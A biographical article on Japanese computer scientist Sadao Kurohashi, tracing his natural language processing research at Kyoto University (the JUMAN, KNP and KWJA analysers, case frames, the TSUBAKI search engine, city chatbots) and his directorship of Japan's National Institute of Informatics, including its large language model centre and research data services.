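# Sadao Kurohashi: Career from Natural Language Processing at Kyoto University to Director-General of Japan's National Institute of Informatics

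## Education, university posts, society offices and honours

Sadao Kurohashi (黒橋禎夫) is a Japanese computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which enables computers to analyse, translate and produce human language. As of late 2026, Kurohashi is Director-General of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo, which conducts informatics research and also runs network and data services for universities. Kurohashi also directs the institute's Research and Development Center for Large Language Models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Until 2023 Kurohashi taught and did research at universities, mostly Kyoto University, with five years at the University of Tokyo in between.

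The English names of Japanese academic ranks vary from one profile to another. When Kurohashi started out, the ranks were, from lowest to highest, assistant (助手, *joshu*), lecturer (講師, *kōshi*), associate professor (助教授, *jokyōju*, a title Japanese universities replaced in 2007) and full professor (教授, *kyōju*). A specially appointed professor (特定教授, *tokutei kyōju*) holds a fixed-term post outside these ranks. The English title in *Kurohashi, Sadao*, an entry in Kyoto University's staff database, is "Program-Specific Professor". In *Kurohashi Sadao 黒橋 禎夫*, an entry in NII's national database of research grants, *joshu* is translated as "Assistant Professor", so Kurohashi's first job appears under two names.

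### Study and university posts

Kurohashi earned a master's degree and a doctorate in engineering at Kyoto University. In slides for a forum of research-data users, *ニューラル自然言語処理の進展と社会課題への取り組み* (2022), Kurohashi dated the doctoral course 1991 to 1993. Other career notes give 1994 as the end date, which agrees with the slides if they count by Japanese academic years, since the 1993 academic year ended in March 1994. An undated United Nations speaker's biography describes the doctorate as a PhD in Electrical Engineering.

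Kurohashi's supervisor was Makoto Nagao (長尾真, 1936–2021), one of the founders of language processing and machine translation in Japan. In his obituary of Nagao, *名誉会員 長尾 真 先生を偲ぶ* (2021), Kurohashi credits him with early methods for splitting Japanese text into words, a government machine translation project that began in 1982, and the idea of translating by analogy, in which a computer imitates existing translations of similar sentences. Nagao was president of Kyoto University from 1997 to 2003, later headed the National Diet Library, and received the Japan Prize in 2005.

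In a column about becoming head of NII, Kurohashi recalled Nagao's view that text (data), not grammar, explains language. Kurohashi traced two habits to this view: building and publishing language tools and corpora (research text collections), and treating language understanding by computer as a job for a whole research community. The column was written some thirty years later and could simplify the past, but the publication list supports it. Kurohashi and Nagao published a joint paper on the structure of long Japanese sentences in August 1992, while Kurohashi was still a doctoral student. Both also worked on the 1995–1996 grant, led by Nagao, that paid for a corpus of grammatically annotated Japanese sentences.

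Kyoto University hired Kurohashi as an assistant in its Faculty of Engineering in 1994. The first grant in Kurohashi's own name came in 1995 from a scheme for young scientists. It funded work on a system that answers questions from a specialist knowledge base. Kurohashi became a lecturer in Kyoto's Graduate School of Informatics in 1998 and moved to the University of Tokyo in 2001 as an associate professor in the Graduate School of Information Science and Technology.

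NII lists 21 nationally funded projects in which Kurohashi took part between 1993 and 2014. Kurohashi led six of them, but none during the Tokyo years between 2001 and 2005. In that period Kurohashi worked on Toyoaki Nishida's project on conversational agents, Yuichi Nakamura's on video that can answer questions, and Hiroshi Nakagawa's on making text readable on mobile phones. The two largest grants that Kurohashi led, on information retrieval (2007–2010) and the analysis of context (2012–2014), came after the return to Kyoto.

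Kurohashi returned to Kyoto University in April 2006 as a full professor in the Graduate School of Informatics and held the post for seventeen years. The December 2022 slides list nineteen people who earned doctorates under Kurohashi's supervision, several of whom went on to teach or run research groups. Kurohashi also contributed to two textbooks on language processing with Nagao and others, published by Iwanami in 1996 and 1998, wrote another alone for the Open University of Japan in 2015, and wrote an introduction to the field with Tomohide Shibata in 2016.

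Kurohashi took on administrative work in the later Kyoto years. Kyoto University's staff database entry *黒橋 禎夫* (in Japanese) lists Kurohashi as head of the undergraduate department of electrical and electronic engineering from April 2020 to March 2022 and deputy director of the university's library network from April 2021 to March 2023. According to Kurohashi's slides, the library post included work on contracts with publishers that combine subscription fees with the charges authors pay to publish open access.

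Kurohashi became director-general of NII in April 2023 and stayed at Kyoto University as a specially appointed professor. Kyoto University lists fifteen course entries under Kurohashi's name for the academic year that ended in March 2023. For each of the next three years it lists a single course, on language information processing, entered once for each of two graduate schools. Supervision declined more slowly, and Kurohashi was chief examiner of seven doctoral theses between September 2023 and March 2025.

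Kurohashi held the joint appointment for three years, from April 2023 to March 2026. The Information Processing Society of Japan's *FIT2026 第25回情報科学技術フォーラム* (2026), the programme of a conference where he spoke on 2 September 2026, lists him as full-time Director-General of NII since April 2026. An earlier copy of his grants database entry, NII's *黒橋 禎夫 Kurohashi Sadao*, lists both employers for fiscal 2025, while the newer copy lists only NII for 2026. Profiles that still list both institutions, including the United Nations biography, describe the period of the joint appointment. Kyoto's own entry, last updated in December 2025, gives the specially appointed post in its heading but an ordinary professorship from 2006 "to the present" in the career list below.

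### Offices in learned societies and public bodies

The main Japanese society in the field is the Association for Natural Language Processing (言語処理学会), which publishes a journal and holds a large annual conference. At the end of 2023 it had 1,210 regular members and 635 student members. On 14 March 2022 its directors elected Kurohashi, a fellow director, as vice-president, with Kentaro Inui of Tohoku University as president. The board's minutes, *第149回理事会 議事録* (2022), record the vote. Directors were next due to be appointed at the general meeting in March 2024, which suggests a term of about two years.

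Kurohashi's other offices of this period had less to do with language processing than with data, libraries and archives. By Kurohashi's own account in the 2022 slides, they were:

- director of the Digital Archive Society from April 2019, and head of its section on industry, content and data from April 2021;
- science officer at the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology from April 2020, a role in which a working academic advises the ministry;
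- chair, from April 2022, of a ministry liaison group on the future of research data infrastructure.

Together with the library post at Kyoto, these made Kurohashi a familiar figure in research data policy before the move to NII, which provides research data infrastructure to universities. The same slides end by listing future concerns, including open science and data-driven research. Kurohashi argued there that language processing had long worked with open data and that other academic fields, and industry, could now follow.

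### Prizes

Kyoto University lists ten prizes for Kurohashi between 2004 and 2018. Each entry gives only a date, an awarding body and a title, so for most of them the prize category is the best guide to what the judges were rewarding.

| Date | Prize | Giver | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2004 | 10th anniversary paper award | Association for Natural Language Processing | A paper in the association's journal |
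| 26 February 2009 | 8th Funai prize | Funai foundation for information science | Work in information science |
| 27 November 2009 | IBM Faculty Award | IBM | Work by university staff |
| 15 October 2010 | 9th Docomo Mobile Science Award | Mobile Communication Fund | Advanced technology (award for excellence) |
| 11 March 2011 | 56th Maejima Prize | Tsushin Bunka Association | Work in communications |
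| 28 April 2011 | 43rd Ichimura academic prize | New Technology Development Foundation | Academic research (contribution award) |
| 4 October 2014 | 20th anniversary paper award | Association for Natural Language Processing | A paper in the association's journal |
| 19 April 2017 | Minister's commendation for science and technology | Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology | Research (science and technology prize) |
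| 2 August 2017 | ACL 2017 Outstanding Paper Award | Association for Computational Linguistics | A paper at the association's 2017 conference |
| 18 June 2018 | AAMT Nagao Award | Asia-Pacific Association for Machine Translation | Contributions to machine translation |

Five of the ten honours came between February 2009 and April 2011, all from companies or foundations outside the NLP societies. In those years Kurohashi's group was applying its language analysis to the whole Japanese web, including in an open search engine. That work may have attracted the attention of people in communications and industry, although the timing alone is not proof.

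Kurohashi's closest colleagues gave the two anniversary awards, which went to individual papers. Winning both, ten years apart, suggests that specialists valued his work over a long period. In 2018 he received the last prize on the list, which the Asia-Pacific Association for Machine Translation named after Nagao, its first president and Kurohashi's supervisor at Kyoto.

Kurohashi's papers have won awards since then, generally with students or former students among the authors. His paper with Kazumasa Omura at COLING 2022, an international conference on computational linguistics held that year in Korea, received an Outstanding Paper Award. It deals with commonsense reasoning, in particular whether a program can predict what is likely to follow from an everyday event. If the fog clears, for example, the program should predict a fine view rather than a loud river. Omura and Kurohashi used a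 program to generate 860,000 such practice questions from web text, without human checking, and trained language models on them.

A longer journal article on the same line of research, by Omura, Daisuke Kawahara and Kurohashi, was one of four winners of the Association for Natural Language Processing's paper award for 2023. According to the association's *第30回通常総会* (2024), the papers for its March 2024 general meeting, the journal had published 38 papers that year, and its editors voted in two rounds, 39 of them in the first and 21 in the second. At the association's 2023 conference, Tatsuro Inaba, Hirokazu Kiyomaru, Fei Cheng and Kurohashi also won one of eleven awards for excellence, selected from 579 presentations, for a method that lets an LLM use several outside tools while it reasons.

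### The ACL Fellowship

In December 2025, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) made Kurohashi a Fellow, his most recent major honour. The ACL is the world's largest professional society for research on language and computing, and it names members as Fellows for outstanding science, for service to the association and the research community, or for education and outreach. There were eleven new Fellows that year, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Alexander Koller becomes a Fellow of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2025).

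ACL (2025) named Kurohashi a Fellow for significant contributions to Japanese NLP and machine translation and for "advancement of the Asian NLP community". NII gives a fuller account in its 11 December notice, *Director General Sadao Kurohashi Selected as an ACL Fellow 2025* (2025). It credits him with a pivotal role in building up the research community across Asia, and mentions the training of researchers and closer international collaboration.

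Kurohashi's career record supports both halves of the ACL's shorter citation. Three decades of work on Japanese support the first half, and other researchers could use much of that work because Kurohashi's group published it. The second half is supported by research on translation between Japanese and Chinese, a Japanese–Hindi translation project under a bilateral exchange programme from April 2015 to March 2017, and doctoral graduates such as Chenhui Chu and Raj Dabre, who worked on translation at Kyoto and kept publishing with Kurohashi after their doctorates.

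## Japanese language tools, corpora and collaborators, 1991 to 2023

Most of Kurohashi's research before the move to NII aimed to let programs work out who did what to whom in ordinary Japanese text. Japanese is written without spaces between words, so a program must first find where each word begins. Word order helps less than in English, because particles after the nouns mark their roles (が *ga* for the subject, を *o* for the object) and phrases can come in almost any order before the verb. Writers also leave out what a reader can guess, very often the subject.

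### One sentence, three steps

Kurohashi (2003), in *自然言語による知識の表現と利用* ("Representation and use of knowledge in natural language"), the final report of a research project, illustrated the problem with a made-up sports text. Its first sentence introduces the hammer thrower Murofushi (室伏選手, *Murofushi senshu*) as the athlete to watch. The next, slightly simplified, runs:

> 昨年、世界記録を更新した。
> *Sakunen, sekai kiroku o kōshin shita.*
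> last year / world record (object) / renewal did
> "Last year, [he] broke the world record."

The Japanese sentence has no word for "he". Recovering it takes three steps.

JUMAN, a morphological analysis program from Kyoto University, uses a hand-compiled dictionary to split Japanese text into words and label each with its part of speech. For example, it splits 昨年世界記録を更新した into 昨年 (last year), 世界 (world), 記録 (record), を (object particle), 更新 (renewal) and した (did).

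**Dependency parsing.** KNP, the Kurohashi–Nagao Parser, groups a sentence's words into phrases called *bunsetsu*, each made up of a main word and any particles or endings that follow it. In Japanese, a phrase modifies one that comes after it. In a sentence made up of the phrases "last year", "world record (object)" and "broke", the first two both modify "broke".

A case frame records the kinds of nouns that a verb takes in each role. For 更新する in the sense of breaking a record, the object would be a record and the subject an athlete or a team. The sentence has an object but no subject, so the program searches the nearby text for a noun that fits and finds Murofushi.

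### The 1994 method for long sentences

In *A Syntactic Analysis Method of Long Japanese Sentences*, Kurohashi and Nagao (1994) reported that programs had difficulty analyzing sentences of more than 50 characters and that almost all methods failed above 80. They attributed this to coordination, as in "John enjoyed the book and liked the play". A program can easily find where the coordinated parts meet, because a word such as と ("and") or a verb ending marks the place, but it is harder to tell how far the parts extend on each side.

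Earlier methods looked for the single phrase most similar to the one before the joint. Kurohashi and Nagao compared whole sequences of phrases, on the assumption that coordinated parts resemble each other throughout. Their method works as follows:

1. **Score the similarity of every pair of phrases.** Two phrases get 2 points if their main words are the same part of speech, and 10 more if the words are identical. Otherwise, nouns get 2 points for each character they share, and words with related meanings in a thesaurus also get points, up to a joint limit of 10. Each matching particle or ending adds 3. "Low-level language" and "high-level language" share four characters in Japanese, so they score 2 + 4 × 2 = 10.

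2. **Find the coordinated parts.** The scores fill a table in which cell *a*(*i*, *j*) holds the similarity of phrases *i* and *j*. If the joint is at phrase *n*, each possible pair of coordinated parts corresponds to a path through the table. The path starts in row *n*, in the column of the second part's last phrase, and moves left one column at a time until it reaches column *n* + 1. It can stay level or climb, but never descend. Its score is essentially the sum of its cells, minus penalties and plus a possible bonus. A step from row *p* to row *q* costs 2 × |*p* − *q* − 1| points, so matching phrases one to one costs nothing. In "my red pen and his pencil", the unmatched "red" costs 2 points. Phrases that usually signal a break in meaning cost at least 7. The program finds the best path by dynamic programming: it works column by column and keeps only the best route to each cell, which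 saves it from trying every path.

3. **Simplify the sentence.** A long sentence may contain several coordinated structures. The program merges those that form a series ("A, B and C") and places smaller ones inside larger ones. If two overlap in an impossible way, it recalculates the one with the lower score. Each structure then becomes a single unit in a shorter sentence.

4. **Parse what remains.** The program parses the inside of each structure first, then the shortened sentence. Each phrase normally attaches to the nearest phrase on its right that it can modify, and links may not cross. A topic phrase ending in は (*wa*) attaches to the last possible phrase instead, and a phrase followed by a comma to the second nearest. At this stage the program also restores words that the writer left out of one coordinated part, such as a shared verb.

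Kurohashi and Nagao set the points by hand, using 30 sentences, and tested the method on 150 others. Of the test sentences, 60 came from abstracts of scientific papers, 60 from a popular science magazine and 30 from an encyclopedia of computer science. For comparison, they wrote a program that imitated the conventional method.

| Sentence length (characters) | Sentences | Fully correct, 1994 method | Fully correct, conventional method |
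|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50 | 50 | 39 | 37 |
| 50–80 | 50 | 35 | 27 |
| Over 80 | 50 | 23 | 10 |
| All | 150 | 97 (65%) | 74 (49%) |

Most of the improvement came in the longest sentences, as one would expect if coordination was the main obstacle. The program correctly identified 190 of the 215 coordinated structures (88%) and 97% of the other links between phrases. But all the test sentences came from technical or scientific prose, so the method may have done less well on conversation or fiction.

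### The Kyoto University Text Corpus

Kurohashi and Nagao acknowledged that statistics from a large corpus would be a better basis for the scores than their own adjustments. The 1995–1996 grant under Nagao paid for such a corpus. According to KAKEN, NII's grants database, Tatsuhiko Tsunoda of Kyoto University and Hiroshi Maruyama of IBM Japan were also on the team. JUMAN and KNP analysed newspaper sentences, people corrected the results, and the team used the errors to improve both programs. The team released new versions of JUMAN in October 1996 and KNP in March 1997. By then the corpus had about 20,000 corrected sentences, and the team had published about half of them.

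Vert (1998), in *Kyoto University corpus project*, put the pace at about 40 sentences per person per hour, which is roughly 500 hours for 20,000 sentences. Researchers could download the corpus from the university but had to buy the newspaper text separately on CD-ROM.

Other researchers used the same framework and saw its limits. In *統語情報と意味情報を統合した日本語句構造ツリーバンクの構築*, Tanaka, Nagata and colleagues (2014) described phrase-based dependency parsing as a foundation of much Japanese language processing, citing the Kyoto corpus as an example. They pointed out that such corpora mostly record only which phrase depends on which, and that the labels do not distinguish, for instance, a main clause from a subordinate one. In *統語・意味解析情報付き日本語コーパスの構築*, the linguists Pardeshi and Yoshimoto (2021) objected that these corpora contain very little information about the constructions that interest grammar researchers.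 Both teams built corpora with fuller grammatical structure. Kurohashi's group also went beyond dependencies, labelling omitted words and expressions that refer to the same thing.

### Text as a source of knowledge

The 2003 project report explains the wider purpose of this work. Artificial intelligence researchers had tried to give computers common sense by writing it out by hand in formal languages. Kurohashi argued that this cost far too much and produced results that were very hard to maintain and extend. Ordinary text already existed in huge quantities, and people updated it as part of daily life. If computers could use it directly, they would also share a medium with the people who consulted them.

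Text is ambiguous, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. For example, a program must match a statement that Murofushi "renewed" (更新する) the record to a question about who "rewrote" (塗りかえる) it. Kurohashi wanted programs to learn the knowledge this requires from dictionaries and large corpora, starting with case frames.

Writing enough case frames by hand was unrealistic because one verb may need several. The verb 積む (*tsumu*), for example, means "load" when its object is baggage but "gain" when its object is experience. In *用言と直前の格要素の組を単位とする格フレームの自動構築*, Kawahara and Kurohashi (2002) therefore grouped examples from parsed text by the verb together with its closest noun phrase, then merged groups with the same usage. Daisuke Kawahara, one of Kurohashi's doctoral students, became his main collaborator on case frames.

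Later work added another round of analysis. In その問題は彼が図書館で調べている ("he is looking into that problem at the library"), the particle は does not show the grammatical role of "problem". The program compares the word with nouns used as the object of "look into" in other sentences, and classifies it as an object too. Kurohashi's project used this method to build case frames for 23,000 verbs and other predicates from 20 years of newspapers, with an average of 14.5 frames each.

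Restoring omitted words proved harder. In a test on 100 articles, the program correctly restored 47.1% of the omitted words, and 55.9% of the words it supplied were right. Kurohashi considered this too low for applications that would use the output directly. The project did better at rewording, producing suitable paraphrases for 77% of 220 test sentences, 11 percentage points more than a simple dictionary method. The research supervisor judged the automatically built case frames superior to earlier hand-built ones in quality and quantity, but regretted that the project had not dealt with basic vocabulary as fully as its proposal had promised.

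The web offered far more text than newspapers. For *Case Frame Compilation from the Web using High-Performance Computing* (2006), Kawahara and Kurohashi used 350 processors to collect 470 million sentences and build case frames with 90,000 verb entries. For *The Effect of Corpus Size on Case Frame Acquisition* (2010), Sasano, Kawahara and Kurohashi built frames from six corpora, the largest with 100 billion words. Larger corpora gave better results, and the improvement had not levelled off at the largest size. This is good evidence for the 2003 argument, since the programs improved with more ordinary text and no extra hand-written rules.

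Researchers outside the group also used the case frames. The citation index NLPExplorer lists a paper by Shunsuke Takeno, Masaaki Nagata and Kazuhide Yamamoto that uses case frames to find omitted elements.

### TSUBAKI and ASPEC

Few researchers had the computers to process the web themselves. Commercial search engines limited automated queries, kept their ranking methods secret and updated their indexes so often that nobody could repeat an experiment exactly. *TSUBAKI* (Shinzato, Shibata and colleagues, 2008) presented an open alternative that searched about 100 million Japanese web pages. Its builders came from Kyoto University, Yamagata University and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), where Kawahara then worked. They collected 218 million pages in three months of 2007, then used 640 processor cores for two weeks to pick out and analyse the Japanese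 ones.

The search engine TSUBAKI used JUMAN and KNP to analyze language. JUMAN gives variant spellings a standard form, so a search for "child" (*kodomo*) finds こども, 子ども and 子供. KNP's dependency links let TSUBAKI distinguish "Japan exports automobiles to Germany" from "Germany exports automobiles to Japan", which contain the same words. A link between two words is rarer than either word alone, so a page that matches the link ranks higher.

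Researchers could send TSUBAKI unlimited queries, see its ranking method and download pages that JUMAN and KNP had already analysed. TSUBAKI was part of a national research programme on the "information explosion", and its public interface had an NII web address. NII's grants database lists Kurohashi as a participant in the programme's infrastructure project, which Jun Adachi of NII led from 2006 to 2010. Kurohashi was therefore helping to build shared research services with NII more than a decade before he became its head.

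For translation, the group helped produce the Asian Scientific Paper Excerpt Corpus (ASPEC). It contains about 3 million matching Japanese–English sentence pairs from paper abstracts and 680,000 Japanese–Chinese pairs from scientific papers. In *ASPEC*, Nakazawa, Yaguchi and colleagues (2016) traced the corpus to a Japanese–Chinese machine translation project that ran from 2006 to 2010. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) built the corpus with NICT and distributes it to researchers who apply, according to JST's *ASPEC (Asian Scientific Paper Excerpt Corpus)*. The Workshop on Asian Translation, where research teams compare their systems, adopted ASPEC as its official dataset.

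### KWJA and the turn to neural models

By the late 2010s neural networks had overtaken older methods in most areas of language processing. Many could turn input directly into output, such as a Japanese sentence into an English one, without a separate grammatical analysis. In the 2022 slides, Kurohashi argued that such analysis was still useful when people explore text without a fixed goal. For example, a company reading customer complaints may want to sort them by problem, cause and possible solution.

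The group developed KWJA, the Kyoto–Waseda Japanese Analyzer. Ueda, Omura and colleagues (2023) called it a "drastic departure" from JUMAN and KNP, which depended on hand-made dictionaries and rules. KWJA uses neural language models already trained on large amounts of Japanese text and trains them further on smaller labelled corpora. It treats each task as a simple prediction. It splits text into words by predicting whether each character begins a word, and parses sentences by predicting which word each word modifies.

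The December 2022 slides compared KWJA with specialised tools. The 2023 paper reported new results and used some different comparisons. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | KWJA, 2022 | Earlier tool, 2022 | KWJA, 2023 | Best earlier result, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word segmentation | 98.0 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 93.5 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.4 |
| Predicate-argument analysis | 73.0 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
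| Typing-error correction | 73.0 | 77.6 | 83.1 | 77.6 |

Predicate-argument analysis identifies who did what to whom, including omitted participants, so it comes closest to the group's original aim. KWJA trailed on this task in both years. Ueda and colleagues suspected that this was because one model was handling too many tasks. When they trained a model for this task alone, the average score rose to 79.3, above the earlier best. KWJA took 2.7 minutes to do basic analysis of 1,000 sentences, while JUMAN's successor Juman++ and KNP together took 1.1 minutes. But the older pair needed 18.4 minutes when predicate-argument analysis was included.

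KWJA still drew on the group's earlier work, using the Kyoto University Text Corpus as part of its training data and KNP to label grammatical features that nobody had marked by hand. In March 2023, *テキスト生成モデルによる日本語形態素解析*, by Kodama, Ueda and colleagues, used a text-generating model to produce the readings and standard forms of words. The model outperformed existing analysers on both.

### City chatbots

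A public service also combined the older and newer methods. In April 2018 Kyoto University's Graduate School of Informatics, an NII research centre and the messaging company LINE signed an agreement with Hyōgo Prefecture and two of its cities, Amagasaki and Tamba. From June 2018 to March 2021 the cities ran trial chatbots on LINE that answered residents' questions about local services.

Each chatbot searched a list of official questions and answers. If a resident asked about removing a wasps' nest, for example, TSUBAKI's search technology looked for similar questions on the list, and BERT, a neural model, predicted whether each answer was relevant. The team had no large set of residents' queries matched to official questions, so it trained BERT on question-and-answer pairs from many local governments.

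According to Kurohashi's slides, city staff welcomed the round-the-clock service and reported that residents used it for matters they might not raise at a counter, such as bullying, or when they did not know which office to ask. The slides are not an independent evaluation, but both cities kept a service going after the trial. Amagasaki launched a revised version in April 2021 and Tamba in April 2022.

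### Collaborators and former students

The 2022 slides match each of Kurohashi's doctoral graduates with a dataset, model or tool:

| Area | Former students and their work |
|---|---|
| Words, grammar and meaning | Daisuke Kawahara (case frames and JGLUE, a language-understanding test); Ryohei Sasano (case frames for nouns); Masatsugu Hangyo (corpus of web-page openings); Tomohiro Sakaguchi (time expressions); Arseny Tolmachev (Juman++); Yugo Murawaki (typing errors) |
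| Translation | Toshiaki Nakazawa and Chenhui Chu (ASPEC); Fabien Cromieres (neural translation); John Richardson (example-based translation); Raj Dabre (translation data) |
| Neural models, images and dialogue | Tomohide Shibata (Japanese BERT); Shuhei Kurita (language and images, also a subject of Chu's); Yin Jou Huang and Hirokazu Kiyomaru (dialogue corpora) |
| Applied data | Eiji Aramaki (medical text); Nobuhiro Kaji (positive and negative opinions); Yoji Kiyota (HOME'S property data); Jun Harashima (Cookpad recipe data) |

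Several of these collaborations continued long after the doctorate. Kawahara completed the degree in 2005, and the Kyoto laboratory later carried both Kurohashi's and Kawahara's names. Kawahara's researchmap profile dates the current post to April 2020, and by 2022 Kawahara was a professor at Waseda University, the "W" in KWJA. Kawahara later worked with Kurohashi on LLM-jp.

From 2018, Aramaki and Kurohashi worked with medical institutes on extracting information from hospital records to help researchers find drug targets for lung cancer and a disease that scars the lungs. By 2022, Aramaki was at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

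Chu and Murawaki are the former students most closely tied to the Kyoto laboratory. Ueda calls it the Kurohashi–Chu–Murawaki laboratory in the documentation for its corpus software, *kyoto-reader*. With other researchers, Kurohashi, Chu and Murawaki wrote a 2025 study of which language an LLM works in internally when it has been trained mainly on a language other than English.

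## Directing the National Institute of Informatics since 2023

In April 2023 Kurohashi went from leading a university laboratory to leading an institute with about 500 people and a computer network that serves more than 1,000 universities and research organisations.

### What NII does

NII is an inter-university research institute (大学共同利用機関, *daigaku kyōdō riyō kikan*), which means researchers from all Japanese universities share it. The government created it in April 2000 from an academic information centre that developed from a library science centre at the University of Tokyo. Since 2004 NII and three other institutes have belonged to one corporation, the Research Organization of Information and Systems.

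According to NII's *2026 概要* (2026), a summary of its activities, the institute has four research divisions, covering theory, computer and network systems, digital content, and information in society. Sixteen centres bring together people from different divisions to work on topics such as quantum information, medical data and cybersecurity. Akiko Aizawa, then a vice-director, explained in the institute's magazine, *NII Today* (March 2023), that even a new assistant professor at NII leads independent research, unlike in the chair system at universities.

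NII had 145 full-time staff in November 2024, according to its *Staff / Budget* page: the director-general, five vice-directors, 68 professors, associate professors and assistant professors, and 71 administrators. Another 32 people held project professorships and similar posts, and 353 worked on fixed-term or short-term contracts.

The institute's best-known service is SINET, the Science Information Network. Its sixth version, SINET6, links every prefecture in Japan, mostly at 400 gigabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in about 20 seconds. Shigeo Urushidani, who headed the network centre in 2023, said SINET had more than three million users. He said its demands differ from those of a commercial network because it connects supercomputers and large experimental facilities, which produce huge and often confidential datasets.

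NII also monitors traffic between national universities and the outside world for signs of cyberattacks. It does not control the universities' internal networks, so it warns them and they decide whether to disconnect a line or restart a system.

A third group of services, the NII Research Data Cloud, follows research data through a project:

- **GakuNin RDM** stores data while the work is going on. Researchers can share files with collaborators and analyse them there, and the system automatically keeps a record that can help show that the work was honest.
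- **JAIRO Cloud** lets universities publish papers and data without building their own online archive. More than 800 Japanese institutions use it.
- **CiNii Research** searches papers, books, datasets and research projects together.

### The route through libraries and data policy

Kurohashi had dealt with these subjects in his last three years at Kyoto, as a science officer at the education ministry and deputy director of the university's library network.

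His work on journal contracts for the library dealt with a problem that NII had also tackled nationally. Shojiro Nishio, then president of Osaka University, recalled in *NII Today* that when journal prices rose sharply, the institute negotiated with major foreign publishers on behalf of Japanese universities.

At the ministry, Kurohashi chaired a group on the future of research data infrastructure, which NII was already building. He also had an older connection with the outgoing director-general, Masaru Kitsuregawa, a database researcher from the University of Tokyo. Kitsuregawa had coordinated the "information explosion" programme, which included Kurohashi's search engine TSUBAKI. This background suited Kurohashi to the job, although it may not be why the selectors chose him.

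### Appointment and term

Kurohashi is NII's fifth director-general. According to NII's list of former directors, Hiroshi Inose served from April 2000 until his sudden death that October, Yasuharu Suematsu for four years from 2001, and Masao Sakauchi for eight years from 2005. Kitsuregawa served for ten years from April 2013. He now heads NII's parent corporation, according to a May 2026 notice from Japan's National Institute for Educational Policy Research.

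In 2000, before NII joined its present parent, a committee set up by the education ministry selected the candidate for first director. The modern procedure may resemble that of a comparable corporation, the National Institute for the Humanities, which announced in *Regarding the Selection of the Director-General* (2026) that it had selected a new head for one of its institutes. The corporation's president will appoint the new head for four years.

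If NII had the same rule, Kurohashi's first term would end in March 2027. But Kitsuregawa's ten years do not divide evenly into four-year terms, so NII's rule may well differ. As of early December 2026, neither NII nor its parent appears to have announced a reappointment or a successor.

Kurohashi was director-general in September 2025, when he presented candidates for professorships and other research posts to NII's steering council, according to the council's minutes. He signed the institute's April 2026 greeting as director-general and has worked full-time at NII since that month. But an undated NII page, *Executives (related to research)*, lists Akihiro Sugimoto, a vice-director, as Acting Director-General without giving a reason.

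### From data platforms to knowledge platforms

Kurohashi set out a programme in two similar texts, both titled "From data platforms to knowledge platforms". One was the *Greeting from the Director General*, dated April 2023, and the other was a signed column in the May 2023 issue of the Information Processing Society of Japan's magazine.

A data platform lets researchers store, move, publish and find data. Kitsuregawa had used the term for SINET, which moves data, together with the Research Data Cloud, which is for sharing and using it. Kurohashi described a knowledge platform as one that would also partly automate interpreting the data and connecting knowledge from different fields.

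Suppose researchers want to predict which parts of a city will need more ambulances during heatwaves. A data platform could give them temperature records, hospital admissions, population figures and papers on each subject. They would still have to learn the technical terms and check whether hospitals defined heatstroke the same way. A knowledge platform could explain the terms, compare the definitions and connect a medical finding about hot nights with the relevant temperature records.

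Kurohashi's case for such a platform began with problems like environmental damage, inequality and regional conflict. He argued that no single field could solve them, and that the humanities and social sciences had to take part. But an expert in one field is an amateur in the others and cannot easily use their data directly, so open data alone would not be enough.

Kurohashi wrote that people had seen the need for a knowledge platform more than ten years earlier, but that conditions had since changed. Data platforms now existed, researchers were beginning to see the value of open data, and AI foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) were becoming able to interpret papers, images and other material. He traced these models to research on machine translation, his own field. The plan resembled his 2003 argument that computers should learn from the texts people already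 write, but it also covered research data and every academic subject.

He had the idea before taking office. Kurohashi's slides from December 2022 already mention knowledge platforms.

Kurohashi saw the cost of building the models as the main obstacle. They required computing on a very large scale, and he called the "growing oligopoly by some international companies" a major issue. The Japanese column specifies overseas companies, but neither text names them or makes clear whether they dominated the computing, the models or both.

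A table in the December 2022 slides, which Kurohashi credited to Daisuke Kawahara, helps explain the concern. It lists eleven large language models released since 2019. Eight came from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, or Microsoft working with Nvidia. Two came from LINE and one from BigScience, an international research collaboration. The largest, Google's PaLM, had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training. LINE's larger model had 82 billion. Size is only a rough guide to a model's quality, but the table shows who could afford to train the largest ones.

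Kurohashi proposed that Japan organise the research, development and operation of foundation models at a national level. This proposal led to LLM-jp in May 2023 and to NII's LLM centre, LLMC, in April 2024.

### Open science and research data since 2023

Kurohashi inherited most of the research data work from Kitsuregawa. Kitsuregawa recalled in *NII Today* that when he became director in 2013, NII's services amounted to little more than SINET4, a network that carried 40 gigabits per second between Tokyo and Osaka and far less elsewhere. His staff raised the national network's speed to 100 gigabits per second in 2016 and 400 in 2022. They began developing the Research Data Cloud in 2017, with no foreign model to copy. In March 2023 Kitsuregawa still described the data platform as taking its first unsteady steps, with 60 institutions able to use it on a trial basis.

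The education ministry's research data "ecosystem" project, which runs from fiscal 2022 to the end of fiscal 2026 in March 2027, was also under way. NII's Keiichi Nakano described its two main parts to university information officers in *研究データエコシステムについての紹介* (2025). The technical part improves the national data platform and connects it to the archives of individual universities and fields. The other covers common rules, standard machine-readable formats, and training for data managers. Researchers need both, because an AI program cannot easily combine datasets that record the same thing in incompatible ways.

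NII set up a centre for the project in November 2022. *2025 要覧* (2025), NII's guide to the institute, lists Kurohashi as the centre's head and vice-director Hiroto Yasuura as its deputy head. Kurohashi has therefore had a direct part in the project, although he did not start it.

NII's *2023年度 国立情報学研究所年報*, the annual report for fiscal 2023, and the later guides make it possible to separate the older work from what began under Kurohashi:

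| Work | Start | Development since April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| JAIRO Cloud | April 2012 | Move to new software, WEKO3, completed in October 2023 |
| Research Data Cloud | Development from 2017, operation from 2021 | Wider use through the ecosystem project |
| SINET6 | April 2022 | Planning for its successor, SINET7 |
| Research data ecosystem project | Fiscal 2022 | Kurohashi heads the centre |
| LLMC | April 2024 | New under Kurohashi |
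| Centre for trust and digital identity | Between March 2024 and May 2025 | New under Kurohashi |

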